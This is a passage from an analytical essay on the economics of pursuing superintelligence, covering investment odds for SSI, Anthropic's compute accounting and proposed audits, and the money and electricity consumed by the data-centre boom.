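| 5 | 2.0% | 3.1% |
| 10 | 4.0% | 9.3% |
| 20 | 16.4% | 86.7% |

The assumed $500 billion is generous. If the stake is a tenth of the company, SSI would have to be worth $5 trillion, or $10 trillion if it later sells enough new shares to halve the investor's portion. Competition could also reduce the stake's value. Sutskever expects rivals to copy any breakthrough, as they have copied earlier ones, and push prices down. He also expects several firms to build superintelligence at about the same time and then specialise, with one firm best at litigation, say, and others at different complicated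 work. If competition cuts the stake's value on success to $50 billion, the break-even chance rises to 40%.

Other considerations favour the investor. Meta's offer suggests that an investor could recover some money even if SSI fails. If the stake could still be sold for $5 billion after ten years, the break-even chance in the original example would be about 3.1%. Investors can also pay in stages and stop if the news is bad. SSI has raised its money in three rounds, and Nvidia, at least, saw some research before it paid. Outsiders can't tell whether the research has passed any test, but someone close to the company might be able to.

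Unlike an ordinary investor, Nvidia could recover some of its stake through sales, because SSI will use part of the money to buy Nvidia's own systems. If Nvidia quickly earned $2.5 billion in profit on those sales, only half of its stake would still be at risk, and the break-even chance would be about 2%. But that profit offsets the risk only if Nvidia couldn't have sold the same chips to someone else, which is doubtful while advanced chips are scarce. Even so, the purchases make the deal weaker evidence of how Nvidia rates SSI's chances. eWeek notes that critics have questioned such circular ties between Nvidia and its customers.

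There isn't enough public evidence to say whether SSI's real chance is above 4%. Sutskever's record is exceptional, and a well-informed company has invested after seeing the work, but SSI has gone more than two years without publishing a result. FutureSearch expects SSI to have a model as good as the leading ones by about June 2030, but even then SSI would be far from being a $5 trillion company. I suspect many careful investors would put the chance below 4% and some would put it well above.

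### From the investor to society

The private return is what the investor gets, while the social return also includes gains and losses to everyone else. They can differ here for three reasons. Customers and patients may gain far more from a superintelligence than its owners can charge for. The system may harm people who never agreed to the risk, above all if its makers lose control of it. And if a rival would have built the same thing anyway, SSI's success changes who gets rich but adds little to the social return.

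The table uses made-up numbers to show how much this matters. Suppose the $5 billion is the whole cost of a project, with the same 15% return and ten-year wait, so it must again earn $20.2 billion on average. Success would be worth $500 billion to the owners, and its chance is 5%, slightly more than the project needs to break even. Each row keeps the assumptions of the rows above it, apart from any it changes.

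| Assumption added | Difference success makes to the total | Average over success and failure | After the $20.2 billion cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owners' gains only | +$500 billion | +$25 billion | +$4.8 billion |
| Other people gain $1 trillion | +$1,500 billion | +$75 billion | +$54.8 billion |
| An 80% chance that a rival would have built an equally good system anyway | +$300 billion | +$15 billion | −$5.2 billion |
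| A 2% chance that either firm's system does $100 trillion of damage | −$100 billion | −$5 billion | −$25.2 billion |
| SSI's system is half as dangerous as the rival's, and replaces it | +$900 billion | +$45 billion | +$24.8 billion |

The net result changes sign twice, although the investor's own prospects are the same in every row. At a discount rate of 3% a year, closer to what governments use for public projects, the cost would be $6.7 billion and the third row would show a gain instead of a loss. The $100 trillion figure is only about a year of the world's economic output, so it is far too low for a disaster that killed everyone.

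The third row depends on whether SSI's research is different. If current methods stall, as Sutskever predicts, the other firms would not reach superintelligence anyway, and a laboratory trying something new is worth much more to society than one more company training the usual kind of model. Sutskever complained to Patel that there are now more AI companies than ideas. If current methods are enough, SSI is probably redundant.

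The last row is SSI's own justification, since the company exists to build a *safe* superintelligence. It requires SSI's system to be safer than the rival's and to replace it. Yet Sutskever expects several superintelligences to arrive at roughly the same time. If so, a careful one from SSI would not remove the dangerous one. He also told Patel that a breakthrough would show competitors that "something different is possible" even if they couldn't see how it worked. SSI could therefore make less careful firms move faster.

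It is also unknown whether SSI's system would be safer. Patel argued that aeroplanes and the Linux operating system became reliable largely because people used them, noticed failures and fixed them, a process unavailable to a company that releases nothing. Sutskever conceded much of this. He said he now placed more importance on releasing AI gradually and in advance, and that even a "straight shot" would end in a gradual release. He also thought it would help to cap the power of the strongest systems, though he wasn't sure how.

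### Tiny chances of enormous payoffs

Under this formula, any chance of success, however small, justifies the investment if V is large enough. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging, after a thought experiment in which an unarmed stranger asks for your wallet and promises an enormous reward tomorrow. You think the stranger is almost certainly lying, but the stranger can keep raising the promised reward until handing over the wallet has a positive expected value. If superintelligence could be worth almost anything, its advocates could justify almost any expense in the same way.

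However, a 4% chance is not tiny. People buy insurance against less likely events, and the example doesn't depend on an astronomical payoff. Competition and taxes also limit what a company can charge and keep, which limits an investor's reward.

The objection is stronger against arguments that count the whole future of humanity as the prize. At that size, a one-in-a-million chance and a one-in-a-billion chance lead to opposite decisions, and nobody has evidence that could distinguish them. The same reasoning would also justify any expense to prevent a tiny chance that superintelligence destroys an equally large future. Supporters of research on pandemics or nuclear war could cite the same prize. Expected value is still useful if the estimate of p rests on evidence that doesn't depend on the size of V, such as results that improve as a laboratory adds computing. SSI has said publicly that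 it has research worth scaling, but it hasn't published the results.

### Postponing other problems

Cole Donovan (2025), in *What Happens When 'Superintelligence' Doesn't Appear in a Few Months?*, argues that the promise of superintelligence harms other work. Donovan, who worked on science policy in the White House, has long supported fusion energy and recognises from that field the claim that utopia is one more round of investment away. In his experience, such promises shift money from hard engineering to quick wins. He thinks superintelligence is worse than fusion in one respect because nobody knows how to measure whether it has arrived.

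Donovan mainly objects to advocates who say that society is badly organised to solve problems such as climate change, so it should put its resources into AI and let AI solve them. He replies that even a superintelligence would need accurate observations of the world. If governments cut science in the meantime, they lose the instruments and trained people needed to make those observations. If the superintelligence doesn't arrive on time, the damage will already have happened. His examples are money moved from clean energy to a dirty grid, weaker education and the loss of climate monitoring.

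Expected returns support him. Suppose that a government can deal with a problem for $100 billion today or $200 billion in ten years, and that a superintelligence, if one exists by then, would solve it for nothing. If p is the chance that one exists, waiting costs (1 − p) × $200 billion on average, ignoring interest, which is less than $100 billion only if p is above 50%. Any harm done during those ten years would raise the threshold. An investor can sensibly back SSI at a 4% chance of success, but at those odds waiting would cost the government $192 billion on average. Anyone who defends the investment as a long shot has to accept that the other problems will probably remain.

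So Donovan has a good argument against postponement, but it isn't an argument against SSI. SSI's backers are private investors, and he doesn't show that they would otherwise have paid for climate satellites or schools. Nor does he identify a public programme that a government cut because it expected superintelligence. His criticism that the models were "bad at math" was already out of date, because AI had reached a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad more than four months earlier. His argument against postponement applies most directly to public money, because a minister can cancel a monitoring programme this year in the expectation of a machine that may be 20 years away.

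## Anthropic: how much computing goes into building stronger models

Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, is harder to judge than SSI because it sells products. Its revenue was about $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and the research that might lead to superintelligence also produces the models its customers pay for. Whether Anthropic wastes resources on superintelligence therefore depends partly on how much of its spending is counted as going toward that goal.

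### What Anthropic says it is building

Anthropic's reason for working at the frontier differs from OpenAI's and Meta's. In a research agenda from May, Anthropic (2026) repeated its earlier position that researchers can't do effective safety work without close contact with the most capable systems. On this view, building strong models is partly a way to learn how to make them safe.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* comes closer to saying where the work is headed. Its subtitle is "Our progress toward recursive self-improvement, and its implications". Anthropic says that full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its own successor without people, hasn't happened and isn't inevitable, but could come sooner than most institutions are ready for.

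An AI would need to be excellent at AI research to build its own successor, but it could still be worse than a good lawyer at law, so it would not have to be a superintelligence. But if each successor were better at building the next one, the result could be Good's intelligence explosion. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has written that if the trend of the past decade continues, AI will be better than people at essentially everything within a few years, which comes close to most definitions of superintelligence.

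Anthropic also describes a less dramatic future in which AI does most of the development work while people still choose the directions and judge the results. In September 2026 Amodei called on the leading developers to coordinate a slowdown, and in December Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that developers must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight. Anthropic is therefore working on systems that could lead to superintelligence, but it hasn't promised to build it.

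### What the September figures cover

Days after Amodei's call, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed that AI developers measure three things: how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents, and how developers allocate their computing. Wheatley (2026) writes in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* that Anthropic included computing because it is "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research.

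Anthropic looked at its own computing for one week, July 13 to 20, 2026. About 6% of the computing it used for AI research and development went to safety research. The share was about 12% within the part of that research that AI leads, as IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) reports. "Leads" here means that Claude does most of a task from general instructions while people supervise, and by August this was true of about 26% of Anthropic's research and development work. (How much faster the research goes as a result is a separate matter, which METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined.)

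The 6% is a low estimate of the computing that makes models safer. Anthropic didn't count work as safety research if it also made models more capable, and it left out the computing that runs its safety classifiers, programs that screen what people ask a model to do and what the model produces. The other 94% therefore includes plenty of work that customers benefit from, and it doesn't measure how much computing goes toward superintelligence.

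Computing is also a poor measure of effort, because safety research often needs much less of it than training a frontier model does. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a project in which a team of Claude agents worked for a total of 800 hours on whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one, using about $18,000 of computing. A thousand such projects would cost about $18 million, which is a trivial sum compared with an AI company's computing bill.

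Both percentages are shares of *research* computing, so readers can't tell from them how much of Anthropic's total computing went to research and how much to serving customers. This is the larger gap for estimating waste. The safety share could be 6% whether research used a fifth of the company's chips or four fifths. A single week may also be unrepresentative, since one big training run could change the proportions.

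Outsiders can't yet check the figures. 박정환 (2026) points out in *Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개* that Anthropic would need to publish its category definitions alongside the results, and someone would have to rerun its sorting program on a random sample of the work. Anthropic plans to bring in independent evaluators with about as much access as its own risk assessment teams have.

### Dean and Larsen's accounting

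Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, set out a fuller system of accounts. They want to make it possible to slow AI development without switching off any chips, by having firms move computing from research to customers. That only works if outsiders can tell whether a firm has really done it. Their accounts have four steps:

1. The firm logs every job that its chips run, with the chip-hours, the type of chip and the person or account responsible. For research jobs it also records the code and data. For customers' requests it records whether the text later feeds into training.
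2. It converts the hours on different chips into one unit, sorts the jobs into those that make models more capable and those that don't, and estimates how much capacity was idle.
3. It publishes the shares, perhaps every two weeks, with its methods, an estimated error rate, and descriptions of around 30 randomly chosen projects that it classed as not adding to capabilities.
4. An outside auditor verifies what the firm has published.

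To show what such a disclosure might look like, Dean and Larsen made up the following shares for a firm that isn't slowing down.

| Use of computing | Share in the example |
|---|---|
| Research that makes models more capable | 64% |
| Customers' requests that the firm later uses for training | 2% |
| Other customers' requests | 19% |
| Classifiers that check for misuse | 4% |
| Research that adds little or nothing to capabilities | 4% |
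| Idle chips | 7% |

The first two rows add up to 66%. In a second example, for a firm that has agreed to slow down, that figure falls to 20% and serving customers rises to 51%. Both percentages are illustrations, not measurements of Anthropic or any other company. The first example looks realistic in one respect, because research that adds little to capabilities makes up 4 of the 68 percentage points that go to research, or about 6%, the same as the safety share that Anthropic reported.

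Dean and Larsen count a job as capabilities work if it has any positive effect on capabilities, even if it also makes models safer. They admit that the line is hard to draw, but think its exact position matters little as long as a firm can't use the supposedly harmless category to make its models much stronger. This definition is sensible for a slowdown, where what matters is how strong models become, whatever their makers intended. But it makes the 66% a bad estimate of the resources that go into pursuing superintelligence, even for the imaginary firm, because the figure would include all of a project that makes Claude better at fixing bugs in a customer's program.

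Firms would also have an incentive to cheat. They could run experiments on computers they leave out of the accounts, or label capabilities research as something else. Dean and Larsen think their basic method isn't robust enough to verify a slowdown, but that additional auditing could keep the error to about 6% even if firms tried hard to deceive the auditors. The accounts would then be accurate enough to distinguish 66% from 20%, but not to detect small changes.

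### Small training runs and a large research bill

Training is the most familiar part of research computing, but it may not be the most expensive. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) disclosed that Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations each. Public estimates had typically been too high.

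Nvidia's H100 chip is rated at 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). If a training run of 10²⁶ operations achieves 40% of that speed, which is an assumption, it takes about 35 million chip-hours. At $2 an hour, close to the research group's estimate of what Anthropic paid in 2024, the run would cost roughly $70 million. Slower, more precise arithmetic might double that. Yet Josh You reports in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. In all of 2023 it spent $433 million.

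So the final training runs for most of these models probably account for a very small part of the total. The rest goes to serving customers and to the work researchers do before and around a final run, including testing ideas, preparing data, training models that never become products, and running Claude to help with that work.

Kaplan attributes most of the recent growth in capabilities to better algorithms, not to more computing. Sutskever gave scale more credit for the years up to 2025. If Kaplan is right, it is unfair to describe Anthropic as a company that just buys larger machines in the hope that its models improve. A better algorithm that halves the cost of training one model can also make the next one cheaper, and might do the same for a narrow system.

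But researchers need computing to find better algorithms and then, as with the transformer, to check that they still work at larger scales, so algorithms can't replace spending on computing. A critic who looked only at the size of the final training run would therefore underestimate what the model cost to develop. Kaplan still calls computing "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

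Kaplan also objects that OpenAI's proposed limits on perplexity would push developers to put more of their computing into reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models attempt problems and coding tasks and learn from their scores. He thinks the measure is easy to game, but he published Anthropic's figures and offered to work with OpenAI on shared measures.

### Who pays for the research

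Financial figures give a rough idea of how Anthropic splits its computing between research and customers, which the September figures don't show. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on research computing in 2025 and $2.7 billion on inference. Research therefore took about 60% of its computing bill and 42% of its total expenses of roughly $9.7 billion. These figures are fairly uncertain because they come from press reports of the company's own projections in December 2025, and Epoch AI derived the inference figure from a reported gross margin of 40% on $4.5 billion of revenue.

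The split may have changed a lot since then, because Anthropic has far more customers to serve. Its revenue for the first nine months of 2026 was $33.2 billion, 13 times as much as a year earlier, according to AP's *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026). Most of the third quarter's revenue came from customers who pay for the tokens Claude processes, and a smaller part came from subscriptions, according to MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026).

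*Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that quarter-over-quarter revenue growth fell from about 144% in the second quarter to about 47% in the third. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic went from an operating profit of $974 million to an operating loss of $567 million after spending $5 billion on short-term computing contracts. The net loss was much larger, at $23.3 billion, but most of it was an accounting charge on the notes Anthropic had used to raise money, not spending on chips or researchers.

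Anthropic had revenue of $17.0 billion and an operating loss of $0.6 billion that quarter, so its operating costs were about $17.5 billion. Revenue covered roughly 97% of those costs, which included research. Customers were therefore paying for nearly all of Anthropic's work on stronger models that quarter, a very different position from SSI's.

If Anthropic stopped doing research and just sold the models it has, it would probably be extremely profitable for a few months. After that, customers would start to leave for better models from OpenAI or Google, or for cheap ones that do the same job. At least some of the research is therefore an ordinary cost of staying in business, like a drug company's search for new medicines before its patents run out.

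Anthropic's future commitments are a bigger gamble. AP reports that the November filing lists $895.4 billion of promised spending on computing and infrastructure, with $70 billion due within 12 months. That total excludes another estimated $150 billion to $175 billion in payments for computing, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026). At the third quarter's rate, annual revenue would be about $68 billion, slightly less than the $70 billion due, so Anthropic needs to keep growing quickly or raise more money.

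If demand disappoints, much of this spending could be wasted through ordinary overbuilding, as when a railway lays more track than its passengers need. The same chips can process customers' requests in the morning and run experiments at night, so the $895.4 billion is not the cost of pursuing superintelligence alone.

### One model with two purposes

Economists call a cost joint when it serves several purposes. A farmer who keeps sheep for both wool and meat can't say how much of the grass went into each. Claude's costs are similarly hard to divide, because customers pay to write code with it and Anthropic uses it to help build the next Claude. As of May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its codebase.

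An invented example shows how much depends on the way one divides such a cost. Suppose that a firm has 100 units of computing and uses 50 for inference for its customers and 50 for research. The research consists of:

- 4 units that only help current products, for example by making them cheaper to run;
- 10 units for an automated AI researcher that no customer will use, and that the firm would drop if it gave up on superintelligence;
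- 36 units for training and testing general-purpose models, which the firm will sell and also use to build better ones.

The 36 units are the joint cost. Here are three rules for working out what the firm spends on superintelligence.

| Rule | Calculation | Cost of pursuing superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Count all research | 4 + 10 + 36 | 50 units |
| Count only what the firm would stop doing if it gave up the goal | 10 | 10 units |
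| Add part of the joint cost, in proportion to the value the firm expects from each purpose (here, a quarter from superintelligence) | 10 + ¼ × 36 | 19 units |

The highest answer is five times the lowest, although the firm has done the same things in each case. If superintelligence has an expected benefit of 15 units, pursuing it is well worthwhile under the second rule and wasteful under the other two.

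Under the third rule, the computing attributed to superintelligence rises with the value the firm expects from it, which is a strange result for the rule that sounds the fairest. If the firm becomes more optimistic and expects three quarters of the value to come from superintelligence, the figure rises from 19 units to 37, even though every chip is still doing the same work. The rule therefore can't be used to judge whether the goal is worth pursuing, though it might be useful for splitting a bill between two departments.

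The second rule is the right one for a firm deciding whether to stop pursuing superintelligence and keep selling models. Stopping would save 10 units, and the 36 units of joint work would continue. Counting all 50 makes sense only if the alternative is to end research altogether, and then the firm would also have to count the revenue it would lose as its products fell behind.

Real accounts are harder to divide than the example. Some of the 50 units of inference might run coding agents for the firm's own researchers, or produce conversations that it later uses for training, as in the 2% row of Dean and Larsen's table. Counting 5 such units as research would raise the first answer to 55.

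If Anthropic's research in 2025 had divided in the same proportions as the invented firm's, the three rules would put the computing cost of pursuing superintelligence at $4.1 billion, $0.8 billion and about $1.6 billion. Nobody outside the company knows the real proportions. Anthropic's categories separate safety from other research, and Dean and Larsen separate work that strengthens models from work that doesn't, but neither approach identifies the work Anthropic would drop if it only wanted to sell good models. The best evidence would be decisions in which a firm passed over a more useful product to pursue superintelligence, such as OpenAI's choice to put an automated researcher ahead of research mathematics.

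The answer also depends on whether one firm gives up the goal or all of them do. Part of the 36 units may only keep the firm level with its rivals. The firm can't safely cut that part alone, but it might be able to if every frontier developer cut back at the same time, as Amodei has proposed. An agreement could therefore save much more than 10 units per firm, but the models that customers use would improve more slowly.

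## The data centre boom: its money and electricity

Anthropic rents much of its computing from companies that build data centres, so a large part of its promised spending will pay for their buildings and chips. Critics who say superintelligence costs too much money and electricity often cite enormous totals for the whole industry, which also cover warehouse robots, film rights and satellites.

### More than $3 trillion in commitments

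By late October 2026, Alphabet (Google's parent company), Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle had committed more than $3 trillion to future spending, according to a Bloomberg count reported in Stanciuc's *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion* (2026). Alphabet accounts for over $1 trillion, nearly eight times what it had committed a year earlier, and Meta for over $800 billion. About $1.3 trillion of the total is for leases that haven't started yet, and $1.9 trillion is for other orders, such as equipment and energy.

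These are promises to pay, and some of the leases run for 30 years. A 30-year lease at $1 billion a year adds $30 billion to the total on the day a company signs it. Such promises don't appear as debts on a company's balance sheet. Axios' *Why Big Tech's AI spending is bigger than you think* (2026) compares them to a family's agreement to rent a holiday house for the next five summers, which a bank would not treat like a mortgage.

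The total includes some obligations that have little to do with AI data centres. According to 凤凰网's *AI基建掀起军备竞赛* (2026), part of Meta's share is for consumer hardware, and Alphabet and Amazon include payments for content licences. But the total also leaves out existing debt and leases that have already begun, so the true obligations are larger in some respects. Adding the $895 billion that Anthropic has promised would count some of the money twice, because the cloud companies will use part of it to pay for data centres already in their totals.

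### Capital expenditure in 2026

Capital expenditure, a company's yearly spending on long-lived assets, is a better guide to what is happening now. *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) gives these spending plans for 2026. SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, replaces Oracle among the five companies.

| Company | Planned capital expenditure, 2026 |
|---|---|
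| Amazon | $220 billion |
| Alphabet | up to $205 billion |
| Microsoft | about $170 billion |
| Meta | up to $145 billion |
| SpaceX | up to $88 billion |
| Total | up to $828 billion |

Without SpaceX the total is $740 billion. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion* puts the same four companies' 2025 spending at $410 billion, while Axios' *The AI investment surge is getting even bigger* (2026) cites a Bloomberg count of $359 billion. Their spending has risen by 80% or slightly more than doubled, depending on the count.

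Some of the increase comes from higher prices. Amazon raised its plan from $200 billion to $220 billion because memory chips had become more expensive, according to Fortune (2026), and Microsoft attributed $25 billion of its budget to the cost of memory and other components. Amazon has told investors that its capital spending also covers robotics and satellites. *Hyperscaler capex > $600 bn in 2026* (IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog, December 2025) estimated that roughly 75% of the largest builders' capital spending was directly tied to AI. At that rate, about $555 billion of the four companies' $740 billion would be for AI.

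Most of the $555 billion isn't directly for superintelligence. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, said in July that even $220 billion would not buy enough capacity to meet customers' demand in 2026, and probably not in 2027 either. He had reason to sound confident in front of shareholders, but Microsoft reported a similar shortage. Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on research computing in 2025, by Epoch AI's estimate, which is 1% of what the four builders spent on capital that year. OpenAI, Google and Meta also do a lot of research, so the industry's share is certainly higher. The comparison is also rough because it sets one year's computing bill against spending on machines that last several years.

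The boom could still waste money for ordinary commercial reasons. The consultants Bain & Co. estimated that AI would need to bring in $2 trillion a year by 2030 to pay for the construction, according to *Data-Center Buildout Goes Big*. In the third quarter of 2026, every company in the table except Microsoft spent more cash on operations and investments than its operations brought in. On October 30, companies in the Nasdaq 100 share index lost over $1 trillion in value, partly because of worries about this spending and partly because of a poor forecast from the chipmaker Intel.

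Lenders have also become more careful. *The $10 Trillion AI Build Meets Its Bankers* (Parekh, 2026) reports that borrowing for AI fell from $113 billion in June to $23 billion in September. If demand falls short of expectations, the buildings and their grid connections could serve other purposes for decades, but the chips inside would lose most of their value in a few years.

### From 55 to 114 gigawatts

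Data centres used about 485 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in 2025, 17% more than in 2024, according to *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* by the International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments. A terawatt-hour is a billion kilowatt-hours. The world used 28,600 TWh that year, according to the IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate*, so data centres used about 1.7% of the total.

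In November 2026 the agency projected about 1,000 TWh for 2030, as Kitson (2026) reports in *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030*. That is slightly more than the 950 TWh it had projected in April. Dividing by the 8,760 hours in a year converts these amounts into average power:

- 485 TWh / 8,760 hours = about 55 gigawatts in 2025
- 1,000 TWh / 8,760 hours = about 114 gigawatts in 2030

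A large nuclear reactor produces about one gigawatt, so the increase would take the output of nearly 60 reactors running without a break.

AI facilities account for about three quarters of that growth, according to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026). In April the IEA expected AI facilities' electricity use to triple between 2025 and 2030. If both figures are right, these facilities used very roughly 190 TWh in 2025, which is about 40% of the data centre total and 0.7% of the world's electricity. This estimate includes electricity used to serve customers as well as for research.

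Data centres can use a small share of the world's electricity and still need a very large share of one region's. In some of the industry's main growth markets, planned data centres would need more power than the whole area now uses at its peak, according to 东方财富网's *国际能源署：数据中心投资激增或使全球电网不堪重负* (2026). Fewer than 100 large AI projects would together need 50 gigawatts, about as much as Britain uses at its peak. Companies won't build all of them, partly because the grid can't connect them in time. *Data-Center Buildout Goes Big* describes two finished facilities in Silicon Valley that stood idle because the local utilities couldn't supply them. An idle data centre is clearly wasteful, but it results from bad timing and has little to do with the goal of superintelligence.

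Some developers are building their own gas-fired power stations to avoid the wait. The IEA calculates that they need to build 30% to 70% more generating capacity than the data centre uses, because the supply has to be reliable while the load varies.

A new data centre's effect on other people's electricity bills depends on where it is built. Where supply is tight, it can force a utility to build power stations and lines, which may raise prices for everyone. Prices may fall where there is power to spare, because a large, steady customer helps to pay for existing equipment. Regulators can also charge data centres for the upgrades they cause. It is harder to charge companies for their carbon emissions, and Kitson reports that the IEA expects emissions from data centres to rise by 70% by 2030.

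### The electricity for one training run

Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models with fewer than 10²⁶ operations each. We can estimate the electricity for a run of that size by assuming that the developer uses Nvidia's H100 chips.

1. **Speed.** An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ 16-bit operations a second. In a large training run it might achieve 40% of that, or 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second.
2. **Time.** 10²⁶ / (4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds, or about 69 million chip-hours.
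3. **Power.** The chip itself draws up to 0.7 kilowatts. Nvidia's eight-chip server draws up to 10.2 kilowatts in all, or about 1.3 per chip, and cooling and electrical losses bring this to about 1.4.
4. **Energy.** 69 million chip-hours × 1.4 kilowatts = 97 million kilowatt-hours, or roughly 0.1 TWh.

That is about 0.02% of the electricity the world's data centres used in 2025, and about as much as 9,000 American homes use in a year.

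This estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of two. With the faster 8-bit arithmetic assumed in the earlier estimate of Anthropic's costs, the run would take 35 million chip-hours and use half the energy estimated here. If the chips achieved only 20% of their rated speed, it would use twice the energy estimated here. Newer chips do more work per kilowatt-hour. A run ten times as large would use about 1 TWh on the same chips, which is still only 0.2% of the 2025 total.

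Electricity is also a small part of the run's cost. At an assumed 8 cents a kilowatt-hour, the run would use about $8 million of electricity, compared with roughly $140 million to rent the chips at $2 per chip per hour. A developer that wastes a training run mostly wastes time on expensive equipment and the time of the people who planned it.

However, 0.02% is far too low for the share of energy that goes into pursuing superintelligence, because it leaves out the rest of a developer's research. At $2 per chip-hour, Anthropic's research computing for 2025 would come to about two billion chip-hours. At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, that would use nearly 3 TWh, about 30 times as much as the single run. Ten developers of that size would use 6% of the data centre total. The 0.02% figure also leaves out the electricity used by chip factories, which the data centre figures don't include.

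The largest omission is inference. The IEA calculates that replacing every conventional internet search with a simple AI text reply would use less than 4 TWh a year. That is less than 1% of the data centre total, but about as much as 40 training runs use. Generating video, reasoning at length or running an agent can take hundreds or thousands of times more energy than a simple reply. If people replaced every search with an agent task that used 500 times as much energy as a simple reply, the total would be close to 2,000 TWh a year, twice what the IEA expects all data centres to use in 2030.

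These numbers suggest that critics of AI's electricity use are mostly objecting to how much people use AI. A company that gave up on superintelligence but kept selling coding agents would save the electricity used for some of its research, but very little else. A narrow system might save much more if it did the same job with a far smaller model, because every request would use less electricity.

### Whether cheaper AI uses less

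Epoch AI's *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, scoring 75% on a PhD-level science test cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, it cost about 0.04 cents, a 750-fold drop. At 13-fold a year, the drop over 18 months would have been about 47-fold, so the speed varies from one ability to another. *The Price of Progress* (2025) collects other estimates, which range from about threefold to 1,000-fold a year, depending on the test and the level of performance.

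Falling costs don't necessarily reduce the total. In 1865 the economist William Stanley Jevons observed that Britain burned more coal as its steam engines became more efficient, because cheaper steam power was worth using for more things. In general,

total energy = energy per task × number of tasks

so the total falls only if the energy per task shrinks faster than the number of tasks grows. The IEA found that the energy for a given AI task has dropped at least tenfold a year, yet AI-focused data centres used 50% more electricity in 2025. If people had asked for the same mix of tasks as the year before, they would have had to ask for about 15 times as many. In fact the mix changed as well, because more of them used agents.

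Efficiency may not have caused the growth, since models also became more capable, which would have attracted customers even at the old prices. But while Amazon and Microsoft can't meet demand, a more efficient model is unlikely to save much electricity, because the company will use the spare chips to serve other waiting customers. Efficiency would reduce total electricity use only once customers had about as much AI as they wanted. The IEA doesn't expect that reduction by 2030, since its projection that electricity use will double already allows for better efficiency.

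Falling prices give buyers a good reason to wait. If prices keep falling 13-fold a year, a job that costs $1,000 today would cost about $77 next year and $6 the year after. A hospital that wants a model to sort old records, and can wait two years, could save nearly all of the cost. Developers' leads are also short. Epoch AI has found that the best open models that run on a consumer graphics chip lag the frontier by a year or less.

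On this evidence, some frontier spending buys only a brief head start, which may be worth a lot to the company but much less to society. The head start has more social value if the new ability is urgently needed, such as finding a treatment for a disease that is killing people now. The waiting strategy also relies on other developers not waiting, because costs fall as they build better models and find cheaper ways to run them. Many of the cheap models learned from expensive ones. If every developer had stopped in January 2025, the science test would probably still cost much more than it does.

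### What the boom adds to GDP

The economist Jason Furman, who chaired President Obama's Council of Economic Advisers, estimates in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (November 2026) that building data centres has so far raised US GDP by about 0.3%. Including the accompanying stock market boom brings his estimate to about 0.6%, since people tend to spend more when their shares rise.

GDP counts only what a country produces, which is why the first figure is small for one of the largest peacetime investment booms in American history. Suppose an American company spends $100 million on servers, and $80 million of that goes to factories in Asia. Investment rises by $100 million, but economists subtract the $80 million of imports, so American GDP rises by only $20 million even though the company owns $100 million worth of servers.

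GDP is a poor test of waste because builders' wages for a data centre count towards it whether or not anybody uses the building. If the data centre turns out to be useless, the loss appears later, as missing revenue. The stock market's boost to GDP is even less secure, because shareholders who spend more when prices rise may cut back when they fall.

Workers producing more with the same effort would be a better sign of lasting value. Furman calls the evidence for this "debatable and not large". CSIS's *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* cites a productivity measure from the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco that removes the effect of working existing staff and equipment harder. The measure grew by just 0.07% in the year to March 2026. Output per hour grew by about 2.5%, but little of that seems to have come from better technology. The 0.07% figure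 doesn't cover models released since then, and companies usually take years to reorganise their work around a new technology. Still, the benefits so far are much easier to find in AI firms' revenue than in national statistics.

GDP figures also don't measure how much the economy would have grown without the boom. Investment in computing equipment and software was only 4% of US GDP in the first half of 2025 but accounted for 92% of GDP growth. Furman, quoted in Fortune (2025), roughly estimated that without the boom, interest rates and electricity prices would probably have been lower, and growth in other industries might have made up about half of what AI contributed.

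### Schmidt and Xu's case for using what exists

In August 2025, *The New York Times* published *Silicon Valley Needs to Stop Obsessing Over Superhuman A.I.*, an essay by Eric Schmidt, Google's chief executive from 2001 to 2011, and Selina Xu, who researches China and technology for him. They begin by saying it is uncertain when anyone will achieve AGI, in a passage that New Savanna (2025) reposted. They worry that Silicon Valley's fixation on AGI alienates the public and leads companies to neglect uses for existing AI. They think the United States could then fall behind China, which they see as more interested in applying AI.

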